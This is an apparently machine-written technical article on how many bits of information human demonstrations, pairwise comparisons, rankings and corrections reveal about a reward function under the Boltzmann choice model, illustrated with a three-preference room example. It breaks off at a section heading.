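# How much a demonstration, a comparison or a correction reveals about a person's reward function

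## How a human answer is turned into bits about a reward

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from what the person does. The system infers a reward function, a rule that gives every possible behaviour a number, higher for behaviour the person likes better. An engineer can write this rule down for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but nobody knows how to do so for most physical tasks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples.

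The machine can ask for a demonstration, in which the person performs the task, or a comparison, in which the person picks the better of two behaviours. It can also act, or propose to act, and let the person change what it does, which is a correction. Each answer narrows down the reward function, and the amount of narrowing can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin.

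A trajectory is a complete behaviour, such as one route through a room, with all its states and actions. Most work on the subject assumes that the reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of features, such as speed or distance from an obstacle. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) makes that assumption for robots that ask their users questions. The robot can measure the features but does not know the weights. These weights are the reward parameters, θ, and learning the reward means learning θ.

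Before any question the machine holds a prior, a probability P(θ) for each candidate θ. When answer c arrives, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

P(θ | c) = P(c | θ) P(θ) / P(c)

Here P(c | θ) is the probability that a person with reward parameters θ would give answer c. This probability has to come from a model of how people choose, so every count of bits depends on that model.

### The Boltzmann model

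The usual choice is the Boltzmann model. The person selects from a choice set C, and the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward:

P(c | θ) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), with the sum over all options c′ in C

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks better options, from choosing uniformly at random when β = 0 to always picking the best option as β goes to infinity. With two options, the probability of each choice depends only on β times the gap in reward. At β = 1, a person picks the better option 73% of the time when the gap is 1 point, 88% when it is 2 points and 99.75% when it is 6.

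Economists have long used the same formula under the name multinomial logit, as Rawat and Rust describe. It is also still the default for language models trained on human preference judgements. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the standard model and proposes only that β vary instead of staying fixed.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that one formula can cover many kinds of human behaviour. To apply it to any of them, a designer has to supply the choice set and a grounding, which maps each option to a trajectory (or a distribution over trajectories) whose reward the machine can evaluate.

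The choice set for a comparison is explicit and consists of the two trajectories shown. A demonstration is also a trajectory, but its choice set is implicit. The model treats the person as having chosen it from every trajectory they could have performed.

A correction, such as pushing a robot arm aside, is harder to convert into bits because the push has no reward of its own. Jeon and colleagues map the push to the trajectory closest to the robot's original that passes through the pushed point and keeps the same start and end, so that the change spreads smoothly along the path. The choice set is then every push the person could have given. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use a much smaller set, with only the corrected trajectory and the robot's own. (Jeon and colleagues list that version separately, as "improvement".)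 The same push therefore has a different likelihood, and carries a different number of bits, under each model. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the designer may get an implicit choice set wrong, since nobody observes it.

### Where the exponential comes from

Jeon and colleagues justify using an exponential, rather than another curve that rises with reward, with a derivation that starts from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. They assume that a person's average reward falls short of the best available by a fixed amount ε. Many probability distributions over the options meet that condition, so the derivation needs another criterion to choose among them.

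The selection uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. For a distribution p it is

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

and its unit is the bit. It is 0 when one option is certain and log₂ n when n options are equally likely. The principle of maximum entropy is to take, among all distributions that fit the known facts, the one with the highest entropy. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the "most uncertain" distribution that still meets the constraints.

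The calculation is short. Maximise the entropy (natural logarithms are easier here) subject to two constraints: the probabilities sum to 1, and the average reward equals the best reward minus ε. Attach a multiplier λ to the sum and a multiplier β to the average reward, then set the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero:

−log p(c) − 1 + λ + β r(c) = 0

Hence p(c) is proportional to exp(β r(c)), where β is the multiplier on the reward constraint. This is the Boltzmann model. Each ε corresponds to one β, which goes to infinity as ε shrinks to zero. When ε equals the shortfall of someone picking at random, β is 0. A still larger ε makes β negative, which describes a person who tends to choose bad options.

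The derivation is a good reason to use the model when only the average shortfall is known, but it is not evidence that people's mistakes follow an exponential. The relation between β and ε also depends on the choice set. A person with β = 1 loses 0.24 points on average when choosing between two options 2 points apart, but only 0.07 points when the options are 4 apart. Someone whose average loss stayed the same across tasks would therefore have a different β for each task. Using the same β for a person's demonstrations and comparisons is a further assumption. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) doubt it in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* because performing a task can be much harder than judging two attempts at it.

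### β has no meaning without a reward scale

The model contains β only as a multiplier of the reward, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. Saying that a person has β = 2 is therefore incomplete without specifying the unit of reward. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels.

Choices alone cannot separate the scale of the reward from β, which describes how reliably the person chooses the option with the higher reward, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. Researchers therefore fix one of the two by convention. Ghosal and colleagues scale the vector of reward parameters to length 1. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) uses a slightly different noise model, sets the noise to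 a standard value and lets the scale of the hidden preference function vary. Many papers leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. To estimate β, a researcher needs a calibration reward, one that the person is pursuing and the researcher already knows. Values of β from studies with different conventions are not comparable. Even within one convention, if the reward is a sum over steps, longer trajectories tend to differ more in total reward, so the same β describes a more reliable chooser.

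### The working identity

The machine's uncertainty before a question is H(θ), the entropy of its prior. After answer c it is H(θ | c), the entropy of the posterior. Nobody knows in advance which answer will come, so the machine averages over the possible answers, each weighted by its predicted probability P(c). The expected information gain is the average fall:

information = H(θ) − Σ P(c) H(θ | c)

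The reduction in entropy has to be averaged over all possible answers, because a single answer can leave the machine less certain than it was. For example, a machine that gives one reward a probability of 0.9 and a rival 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits. An answer that is nine times more likely under the rival makes the two equally probable and raises the entropy to 1 bit, even though it corrects an overconfident belief. The average reduction over all answers is never negative.

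In that form the calculation needs a fresh posterior for every possible answer. A rearrangement avoids this. Write the two entropies as a single average over pairs of θ and c:

information = Σ P(θ, c) log₂ [P(θ | c) / P(θ)]

By Bayes' rule the ratio P(θ | c) / P(θ) equals P(c | θ) / P(c). Substitute it, split the logarithm, and the sum becomes

information = H(answer) − Σ P(θ) H(answer | θ)

The information an answer gives about θ is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if θ were known, which comes from the person's own noise. This is the mutual information between θ and the answer, and Jeon and colleagues propose that a robot use it to decide which kind of feedback to request next.

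Houlsby and colleagues brought this form into active learning, the study of how a machine should choose its questions, partly for computational reasons. Parameters may have many dimensions, but a yes/no answer has only two values, so its entropy is trivial to compute. This is mostly not true of demonstrations, where the answer is a whole trajectory. Ghosal and colleagues compute the gain exactly for comparisons and, for demonstrations, estimate it from a small number of simulated ones. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) sets out the algebra for this form line by line.

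Bıyık and colleagues use the identity to explain why some questions that seem informative are useless. A robot that knows only that its user prefers some speed between 0 and 10 metres per second might ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. The question divides the candidate speeds evenly, but the user can hardly tell the options apart. In the extreme case, the two options are equally good under every θ. The answer is then a coin toss with 1 bit of uncertainty, all of which remains when θ is known, so the gain is zero. If instead half the candidate rewards make the user almost certain to choose one option and the other half make the user almost certain to choose the other, the answer again has 1 bit of uncertainty beforehand. Almost none remains once θ is known, so the gain is close to 1 bit, the maximum for any two-way question.

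### A demonstration as one choice or as many

Using the identity requires P(c | θ), which can be written in two ways for demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues treat the whole trajectory as a single choice from the set of all trajectories. Ghosal and colleagues, and later Larian and colleagues, treat a demonstration as a series of choices. At each state, the person picks an action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times the action's value, and the probability of the trajectory is the product of these action probabilities.

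Whether choosing a whole route and choosing turn by turn give the same probabilities depends on how the value of a turn is defined. Suppose turning left at a junction leads straight to the goal, turning right leads to a second junction with two routes to the goal, and all three routes have equal reward. If the person chooses among whole routes, each has a probability of 1/3. If they choose turn by turn, and the value of a turn is the reward of the best route beyond it, left and right tie at the first junction. The left route then has a probability of 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each, even though the person doesn't prefer the left route. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) describes this distortion, known as label bias, in which the number of branch points along a route affects its probability.

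A "soft" value corrects this by counting all the routes that a turn leads to. The right turn leads to two routes, so its probability rises to 2/3 and the probability of each route returns to 1/3. Gleave and Toyer show that with this correction, the action-by-action model and the whole-trajectory model are equivalent whenever actions have deterministic outcomes.

The whole-trajectory and action-by-action versions differ when outcomes depend partly on chance. A person on a slippery floor can choose where to step but not whether to slip, so, as Ghosal and colleagues note, they cannot select a trajectory in advance. Maximising entropy over whole trajectories also counts the randomness of the floor, and Gleave and Toyer show that the resulting model favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. The action-by-action version is the right one for random environments.

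### Three tastes and sixty-four routes

In a small example where the bits can be counted exactly, a robot carries things across a room for a user with three independent yes/no preferences: whether it should cross the rug, whether it should pass close to the window, and whether it should move fast. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. θ is three signs, such as (+, −, +), so there are eight equally likely candidates and the prior entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The robot cannot expect to gain more than 3 bits in total, however many questions it asks.

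The room offers 64 routes. Eight are "committed" routes, which go to one extreme or the other on each of the three features, with one route for every combination. A committed route scores the number of tastes it matches minus the number it goes against. Whatever the user's tastes, one committed route scores 3, three score 1, three score −1 and one scores −3. The other 56 routes are neutral. They run half on the rug and half off it, keep a middling distance from the window and a middling speed, and score 0 under every θ. They represent the many things a person could do that are unrelated to these tastes. Ghosal and colleagues built a similar toy problem, with a few options that strongly reflect a preference and a larger number that reflect it less strongly.

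| Query | What the person chooses from | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | all the routes in the room | 64 |
| Comparison | two routes that the robot shows | 2 |
| Correction | a committed route that the robot proposes, and the three routes that differ from it in one feature | 4 |

In a correction, the user can flip one feature of the proposed route or leave the route unchanged, which also counts as an answer. A flip raises the score by 2 if it fixes a mismatch and lowers it by 2 if it breaks a match. Actions in this room are deterministic, so a demonstration counts as one choice among the 64 routes.

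The scale of the reward is also fixed, because every entry of θ is +1 or −1 and β multiplies points of score. The unit-length convention of Ghosal and colleagues would divide every score by √3, so a user with β = 1 on the scale used here would have β ≈ 1.73 on theirs.

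## Why a two-way comparison carries at most one bit

When the robot shows its user two routes and asks which is better, it gets one of two answers. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, state that such an answer carries at most 1 bit. They give no proof, but a short one follows from the working identity, which subtracts the person's own noise from H(answer). The noise is an average of entropies, which are never negative, so the information cannot exceed H(answer). If the machine expects the person to pick the first option with probability q, H(answer) is the binary entropy:

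h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

The slope of h is log₂ [(1 − q)/q], which is positive below q = 1/2 and negative above it, so h peaks at q = 1/2, where it equals 1.

The argument doesn't depend on trajectories, features or the Boltzmann model. If someone whose reward function has a thousand parameters compares two ten-minute videos, their choice still reveals at most 1 bit about that function.

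The one-bit limit applies to the average over both answers, so a single answer can reveal more. Suppose only one of eight equally likely reward functions would make the person say yes. A yes then identifies the reward function and yields 3 bits, but it comes only one time in eight. A no yields 0.19 bits, so the average is 0.54 bits.

An answer carries a full bit only if the machine's prediction is 50/50 and the person answers without error whatever their θ. When the two trajectories are nearly equal in reward, as with the speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, the prediction is close to 50/50 but the person often errs. A good pair has a large reward gap of uncertain sign. With β = 1 and a gap that is equally likely to be +2 or −2 points, the answer carries 0.47 bits. If the gap is +0.2 or −0.2, the person picks the better option only 55% of the time and the answer carries 0.007 bits.

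Informative pairs also become scarcer as the posterior concentrates around one θ. The machine can then predict the answer wherever the reward gap is large, so only near-ties remain uncertain, and unless β is infinite, the answers to those are mostly noise. Late comparisons therefore tend to carry much less information than early ones.

### What errors cost

Suppose the person picks the better option with probability p, and the machine assigns each option an equal probability of being better. This is a binary symmetric channel, in which one bit (which option is better) is flipped with probability 1 − p. The answer has an entropy H(answer) of 1 bit. The person's errors account for h(p) bits of that, where h is the binary entropy function, so the answer carries 1 − h(p) bits about which option is better.

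| Accuracy p | β × reward gap that produces it | Bits per comparison | Comparisons per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.03 | 34 |

At 90% accuracy, almost half the information is lost because the machine has no way to identify the wrong answers. Listing the errors in a long series would take 0.47 bits per answer.

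The ceiling also limits how fast a machine can learn. If M rewards are equally likely, the initial entropy is log₂ M bits, and identifying the right one means reducing it to zero. Each comparison removes at most 1 bit on average, even if the machine chooses it based on earlier answers, so the average number of comparisons needed is at least log₂ M. That is 3 for eight rewards and about 20 for a million.

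When θ is continuous, no finite number of comparisons identifies it exactly. An error-free comparison can only shrink the feasible region, the set of θ consistent with all the answers so far. On average, it can at most halve the region, so reducing the region to a thousandth of its size takes about ten comparisons.

Errors raise the number of comparisons needed. If every answer is 75% accurate, gaining 3 bits takes at least 16 comparisons on average. No finite number of such answers can identify one reward in eight with certainty.

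### Pairs of routes in the room

In the room with three yes/no tastes, the robot might compare the committed route (+, +, +) with its opposite, (−, −, −). The gap between them is twice the sum of the three signs in θ. It is 6 points in size for the quarter of possible users whose three signs are equal, and 2 points for the rest. The gap is never zero, and each route is better for half the users, so at infinite β the answer carries exactly 1 bit.

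At β = 1 the users with a 6-point gap choose correctly 99.75% of the time, which leaves 0.02 bits of noise. Those with a 2-point gap choose correctly 88% of the time, which leaves 0.53. The weighted average is 0.40, so the comparison carries 0.60 bits. (The average accuracy is 91%, and putting that single figure into 1 − h(p) would give only 0.56. The function curves upward, so a mixture of easy and hard cases carries more than its average accuracy suggests.)

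The same calculation for other pairs gives:

| Pair of routes | Bits at infinite β | Bits at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposite committed routes | 1 | 0.60 |
| Two committed routes that differ in one feature | 1 | 0.47 |
| Two committed routes that differ in two features | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| A committed route and a neutral one | 1 | 0.30 |
| Two neutral routes | 0 | 0 |

Comparing two routes that differ in two features reveals little about a person's reward function, even if the person always chooses the better route. For half the users, one difference is an improvement and the other is equally bad, so the two cancel and neither route is better for them.

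Three comparisons are enough to identify θ at infinite β: one for the rug, one for the window and one for speed, with the other two features held fixed each time. This matches the lower bound of log₂ 8 = 3 comparisons. At β = 1, the same three comparisons yield 1.42 bits, less than half of the 3 bits the robot needs.

### Choosing the pair

To search for the best pair, a machine samples values of θ from its current belief. For each candidate pair, it computes the probability of each answer under every sampled θ. The entropy of the averaged probabilities estimates H(answer), the average of the entropies under each θ estimates the noise, and their difference estimates the expected information gain. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 random pairs for each simulated task and searched among them.

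That paper set out to replace an older method called volume removal. After answer c, volume removal multiplies the probability of each θ by P(c | θ), as Bayes' rule does, but leaves out the division by P(c). The total probability that remains is P(c), so the answer has "removed" 1 − P(c). For options A and B, the expected amount removed is

1 − P(A)² − P(B)²

and the method picks the pair for which this is largest. The maximum is 1/2, and any pair with a 50/50 prediction reaches it. Whether the uncertainty comes from θ or from the person's noise makes no difference to the score.

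All five kinds of pair in the table therefore score 1/2, including the two neutral routes, and so does the same route shown twice. A query made up of identical options is the worst choice under information gain, but Bıyık and colleagues prove that it is always among the best under volume removal.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked reasonably well in practice. *Asking Easy Questions* attributes this to imperfect optimisation, because the search often stops at a locally best pair before it finds a useless one. The flaw still shows in the paper's simulations of four tasks, where simulated users averaged 5.1 to 6.0 wrong answers per run under volume removal, against 2.8 to 3.5 under information gain. Human participants also found the information-gain questions easier.

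Both methods are greedy, meaning that they choose the best next question without planning the ones after it. Finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable in general. *Asking Easy Questions* claimed that greedily maximizing information gain is guaranteed to be near-optimal. The 2020 paper by Bıyık and colleagues contradicts this. The guarantee requires adaptive submodularity, under which a question's expected value can never rise after other answers come in, and information gain lacks this property.

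The property fails for the overconfident machine, which gives the two rewards probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. An error-free question that separates them is expected to yield 0.47 bits if asked first, but 1 bit if a surprising answer to another question has made the rewards equally likely. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, note that choosing questions greedily can do far worse than the best sequence in contrived cases, though it usually performs well. The one-bit ceiling and the log₂ M bound don't depend on the property or on how questions are chosen.

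### The geometry of a good pair

With a linear reward, the reward gap between two trajectories is θ · x, where x is the difference between their feature vectors. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) use this to describe an informative pair when all feature vectors lie inside a ball of radius 1. The machine predicts 50/50 when x is perpendicular to its current estimate of θ, since the estimated gap is then zero. The person's answer is less noisy when the gap is large, which favours a long x. Together these conditions put the two feature vectors at opposite ends of a diameter perpendicular to the estimate.

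However, distance is only a rough guide to how much a comparison reveals. In the room, committed routes that differ in two features are farther apart than those that differ in one, but comparing them gives less information because the differences can cancel. When x is perpendicular to the estimate, any gap in reward must come from the part of θ that the machine has not yet learned. The machine should therefore prefer a perpendicular direction in which it is still very uncertain about θ.

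This geometry also means that as the estimate approaches the true θ, trajectories perpendicular to it have a reward near zero, so the user keeps seeing mediocre options. Dennler and colleagues propose CMA-ES-IG to avoid this. The method draws candidates from a distribution that moves towards behaviours the user has ranked highly, clusters the candidates, and shows the centre of each cluster so that the options remain distinct.

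A test with 100 simulated users compared CMA-ES-IG with pure information gain. Each user ranked four trajectories 30 times. Under pure information gain, the average reward of the options was 0.00 whether θ had 4, 8, 16 or 32 dimensions. Under CMA-ES-IG, it ranged from 0.82 in 4 dimensions to 0.53 in 32. Pure information gain learned θ more accurately in 4 and 8 dimensions, but CMA-ES-IG was more accurate in 16 and 32. This reversal doesn't contradict the theory, because the test measured the angle between the learned θ and the true one rather than bits, and the information-gain method was greedy and used an approximate objective.

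### Choosing many pairs in advance

Developers of language models often send comparisons to annotators in large batches, so they have to choose every pair in a batch before seeing any answers. The value of a pair then depends on the other pairs in the batch. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) studies this problem for Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on preference data without fitting a separate reward model.

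For each pair, let g be the vector that records how the difference in reward changes with each parameter. With a linear reward, g is just x. A design D assigns each pair a probability of going to an annotator, and its information matrix is

Σ_D = average of g gᵀ over pairs drawn from D

The matrix is large in directions where the chosen pairs differ a lot and small where they hardly differ. Two near-duplicate responses have a g close to zero and contribute almost nothing. Han and colleagues then prove that the loss in quality of the trained model, after n comparisons, is proportional to

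trace(I Σ_D⁻¹) / n

up to constant factors. Here I is a second matrix, which weights each direction by how much an error there would change the model's output. (Where Σ_D has no ordinary inverse, a generalised one takes its place.) The result includes an upper bound for Direct Preference Optimization and a lower bound for any method of learning from the same answers, so a developer can choose D by making the trace small.

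If every direction in the room example has equal weight, dividing the comparisons equally among the three single-feature pairs gives a trace of 2.25. Dividing them among the four possible pairs of opposite routes gives 0.75, so by this criterion the same accuracy takes a third as many comparisons. Repeating only one opposite pair gives no information about two of the three directions. Answers to that pair depend only on the sum of the three signs, so even endless repetition at β = 1 yields at most 1.81 of the 3 bits, although this is the best single question in the table.

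Σ_D does not count bits, however, and it can overstate how much a pair reveals. Fisher information, the standard measure of how precisely a Boltzmann answer locates θ, multiplies each g gᵀ by the variance of the answer, p(1 − p). Σ_D omits this factor. The theorem assumes bounded rewards, which keep the factor within fixed limits, so the constants can absorb it. But a fluent response and a string of gibberish may have very different features and contribute a great deal to Σ_D, even though the annotator will almost certainly choose the fluent one and the answer therefore carries almost no information.

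The experiments support choosing pairs deliberately. Han and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews with only 175 comparisons, and Pythia-2.8B on 50% or 60% of a public set of 160,800 dialogue comparisons. In both cases, their selection method produced better results than an arbitrary selection of the same size. Both models are small and old, and neither experiment tested selection by information gain.

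### Questions with more than two answers

The proof of the one-bit limit also works for K possible answers. H(answer) is then at most log₂ K, so the answer reveals at most log₂ K bits about the reward function. It reveals that much only if all K answers are equally likely and the person makes no errors.

Adding an "about equal" button to a comparison raises the maximum information per answer to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Bıyık and colleagues model the button with a threshold δ for the smallest difference a person can readily perceive. With δ = 1 and β = 1, comparing opposite routes in the room yields 0.70 bits instead of 0.60. The gain comes mostly from users with a 2-point gap, who press the button 22% of the time, while those with a 6-point gap almost never do. The button therefore gives the robot some information about the size of the gap as well as its sign. In simulations in *Asking Easy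 Questions*, adding the button reduced wrong answers from about three per run to between 1.1 and 1.7 when questions were chosen by information gain.

A person's choice of the best of K trajectories reveals at most log₂ K bits. If the robot shows all eight committed routes, a perfect chooser picks the one that matches every taste, which reveals all 3 bits. At β = 1 the choice reveals 1.42 bits, the same total as from the three single-feature comparisons, because the Boltzmann probability of each committed route is the product of the probabilities of three independent choices, each 88% accurate.

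A full ranking of K trajectories has K! possible answers, so it carries at most log₂ K! bits, or 4.58 bits for four trajectories. Comparing the same four in all six pairs cannot reveal more if the person is consistent, since the ranking already fixes every pairwise answer. Myers and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model for rankings, in which the person picks the best option by the Boltzmann rule, then the best of those left, and so on. The number of possible rankings grows so fast with K that they estimate the information gain from sampled rankings instead of summing over all of them. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) adds scaled comparisons, where the person also indicates how strong the preference is. An answer on a ten-mark scale carries at most 3.32 bits.

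The most information a response can carry can be far below these higher ceilings. A ranking of five trajectories has a ceiling of 6.91 bits, but it carries at most 1 bit if the reward depends on a single feature, only the sign of that feature's weight is unknown, and the person makes no errors. The person can then rank the trajectories in only two ways, from least to most of the feature or the reverse.

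Rankings can also reveal things that pairwise comparisons cannot. Myers and colleagues consider answers from a group of people with different rewards, where nobody has recorded who gave which answer. Earlier theoretical work had constructed cases in which no number of pairwise comparisons can separate the different rewards. For a mixture of two reward functions, rankings of six trajectories are enough to separate them in all but exceptional cases.

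## Why a near-optimal demonstration can carry many bits, and when it carries none

A demonstration is a choice among the N trajectories available to the person, so it carries at most log₂ N bits. It also can't carry more than H(θ), the machine's uncertainty about the reward function before it sees the demonstration. In the room, 64 routes would allow 6 bits, but the user's three yes/no tastes contain only 3, so a demonstration carries at most 3.

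The number of possible trajectories grows very fast with the size of the task. A person who crosses a 10 by 10 grid from one corner to the opposite one can choose among 48,620 shortest routes, so the choice of route could carry up to 15.6 bits. Ghosal and colleagues use grids of this size with 1,000 candidate rewards. A demonstration there can reveal at most 10 bits about the reward, because the entropy of θ is no higher than that.

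The information a demonstration can carry doesn't grow indefinitely with its length either. An error-free person with one best action in each state takes the same action every time they return to that state. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, use this to bound everything such a person could reveal in a given environment. A policy fixes what the person does in every state. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are only |A|^|S| policies an error-free person could follow, so watching them forever yields at most |S| log₂ |A| bits, or H(θ) if that is smaller. Ten states with two actions each allow at most 10 bits.

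The actual information can be far below these ceilings. If the person always takes the single best route, θ determines the answer, so the noise term in the working identity is zero and the information equals H(answer). An error-free demonstration therefore carries exactly as many bits as the machine's uncertainty about which route is best. If the robot whose user prefers some speed between 0 and 10 metres per second measures speed to the nearest 0.1, it has about 100 possible answers to distinguish, and one demonstration carries about 6.6 bits. The user would have to answer at least seven comparisons to convey as much. But if one route is best under every candidate reward, the machine can predict the demonstration and learns nothing from it.

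### Many cuts at once

Write f(A) for the feature vector of a trajectory A. With a linear reward, an error-free person who prefers A to B reveals that

θ · (f(A) − f(B)) ≥ 0

The values of θ for which the left side is zero form a plane through the origin (a line if there are two weights, a hyperplane if there are more than three). The answer cuts the space of rewards along this plane and rules out the rewards on one side. If a demonstration of A is error-free, the same inequality holds for every alternative B, so the demonstration makes N − 1 cuts at once.

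Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to reach a goal near a rug. Its reward has three weights, for going on the rug, getting the rug dirty and reaching the goal. A comparison between a route over the rug and a route around it eliminates the rewards under which going on the rug is good. It reveals nothing about the goal, since both routes end there. A demonstration of the route around the rug eliminates those rewards and the ones under which the goal is bad, because the person could have stopped somewhere else. It also eliminates the rewards under which dirtying the rug is good, because the person could have grazed its edge and didn't.

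### Why the cuts overlap

A demonstration in the room imposes 63 cuts, yet it carries at most 3 bits. Suppose the user demonstrates the committed route (+, +, +), and allow θ to be any three numbers for the moment. The three committed routes that differ from it in one feature give

θ₁ ≥ 0, θ₂ ≥ 0, θ₃ ≥ 0

The other 60 cuts follow from these. Routes that differ in two features give inequalities such as θ₁ + θ₂ ≥ 0, which must hold if both terms are positive. The opposite route and all 56 neutral ones give θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ ≥ 0, which follows in the same way. Three perpendicular cuts leave one eighth of all directions for θ, a reduction of 3 bits. Adding a thousand more neutral routes to the room would not change this.

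The limit is stricter with only two weights. Each inequality cuts the plane along a line through the origin, and the region that satisfies all of them is a wedge, however many there are. A wedge has at most two sides, so the other inequalities are redundant.

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work through such a case in a grid of six cells, one grey and the rest white, with an exit in one corner. The weights are w₀ for a white cell and w₁ for the grey one. They show that the start of a demonstration matters as well as the number of alternatives:

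- Where the way through the grey cell and the way around it are equally long, a demonstrator who goes around reveals that w₁ ≤ w₀. Heading for the exit at all reveals that w₀ ≤ 0, since otherwise it would pay to stay and collect more reward. The two weights could still be equal.
- From the top right cell, going around takes two extra moves. A demonstrator who goes around anyway reveals that w₁ ≤ 2.539 w₀, so the grey cell must be at least two and a half times as bad as a white one. (The exact figure comes from discounting later rewards by 10% per step.)

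If every direction of the pair (w₀, w₁) was equally likely beforehand, the easier choice leaves one eighth of them, a reduction of 3 bits, and the detour leaves 6%, a reduction of 4.1 bits. These figures apply only to these particular choices, while the expected gain would average over every route the person might have taken. The detour also rules out every direction that the person's whole policy would rule out, so further error-free demonstrations in that grid could add no information.

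Brown and Niekum use linear programming to find the cuts that matter. They check each cut's inequality in turn and discard it if the remaining ones already imply it. They then pick a small set of demonstrations that covers all the remaining cuts. In 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, these demonstrations contained 17 state-action pairs on average, and a machine that learned from them chose the wrong action in fewer than 1% of states. Most of what an error-free person would do in those grids was therefore redundant as evidence about the reward.

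Researchers also use these cuts to plan the demonstrations that robots give people, most recently in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026). *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) shows that if each example eliminates a fixed set of candidate rewards, an example shown later can't eliminate more of them than it would have earlier, because other examples may already have removed some.

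### Repeats, ties and teachers

Overlap is greatest when the person gives a second demonstration from the same start. If they make no errors and have a single best route, they take it again. The repeat makes the same cuts as the first demonstration, so H(answer) is zero and the repeat carries no information. To learn more from this person, the machine has to change the starting point or the surroundings so that the remaining candidates disagree about the best route.

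Ties are an exception. If A and B are equally good and the best available, the person may take A one day and B the next. These choices imply that θ · (f(A) − f(B)) is at least zero and at most zero, so it must equal zero, which confines θ to a plane. Methods that measure uncertainty by the volume of the feasible region can then fail, because a plane has no volume. An older algorithm that Brown and Niekum examine reported zero uncertainty after such a tie, even though there was no evidence about the relative rewards of two of the cell colours. Measuring entropy over a discrete set of candidates avoids this problem, since the candidates on the plane still count.

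A demonstration can also carry more information than its cuts suggest if the person is deliberately teaching. A good teacher would choose the most informative example, so the machine can treat a reward as less likely if a good teacher with that reward would have shown something else. Brown and Niekum built a learner that does this, and it learned faster than a standard Bayesian learner in a simulated ball-sorting task with 50 random rewards. But they generated the demonstrations with their own algorithm for choosing informative examples, so the assumption of a good teacher was close to correct by design.

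### The room at different levels of noise

In the room, the information in a demonstration has an exact formula for any β. A committed route earns a factor of e^β in the Boltzmann formula for every taste it matches and e^−β for every taste it goes against. Adding up all eight committed routes gives (e^β + e^−β)³, which is (2 cosh β)³. The 56 neutral routes score 0 and contribute 1 each. The probability that the user takes a committed route is therefore

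P = (2 cosh β)³ / ((2 cosh β)³ + 56)

P is the same for every θ, so a neutral route reveals nothing about the user's tastes. A committed route again amounts to three independent choices, each correct with probability σ(2β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function. In total,

information = P × 3 × (1 − h(σ(2β)))

| β | Chance of a committed route | Bits if the route is committed | Bits per demonstration |
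|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 34% | 1.42 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 88% | 2.61 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 99% | 2.93 | 2.91 |
| infinite | 100% | 3 | 3 |

An error-free user reveals all three tastes in one demonstration. At β = 1, the demonstration carries only about a sixth as much information, mainly because of the neutral routes. No single one is attractive, but there are so many that the user takes one about two times in three.

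### When errors add information

In the room, noise can only reduce what a demonstration reveals, because all tastes are equally strong and only their signs are unknown. Suppose instead that each taste is either weak or strong, with equal probability, which raises H(θ) to 6 bits. An error-free user still takes the route that matches all three signs, so the demonstration still carries 3 bits, and repeating it in the same room would never reveal which tastes are strong. A noisy user goes against weak tastes more often than strong ones, so a machine given β and the two possible strengths could learn all 6 bits from enough repeated demonstrations.

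For a single choice, the effect is easiest to see with two routes and two equally likely rewards. Route A beats route B by 0.1 points under one reward and by 3 points under the other. An error-free person always takes A, so the choice carries no information. At β = 1 the person takes A with probability 0.525 under one reward and 0.953 under the other. The machine's prediction for A is the average, 0.739, so

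information = h(0.739) − ½ [h(0.525) + h(0.953)] = 0.829 − 0.637 ≈ 0.19 bits

An error-free choice depends only on which route is better, and the machine already had that information. How often the person errs also depends on how much better that route is. In 20 choices, this person would take route A about 10 or 11 times under one reward and 19 under the other.

The information in one choice peaks at about 0.26 bits at a moderate noise level, near β = 2. It falls to zero as β approaches zero, because the choice becomes random, and as β goes to infinity, because the person stops making mistakes.

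### How much more informative noise can be

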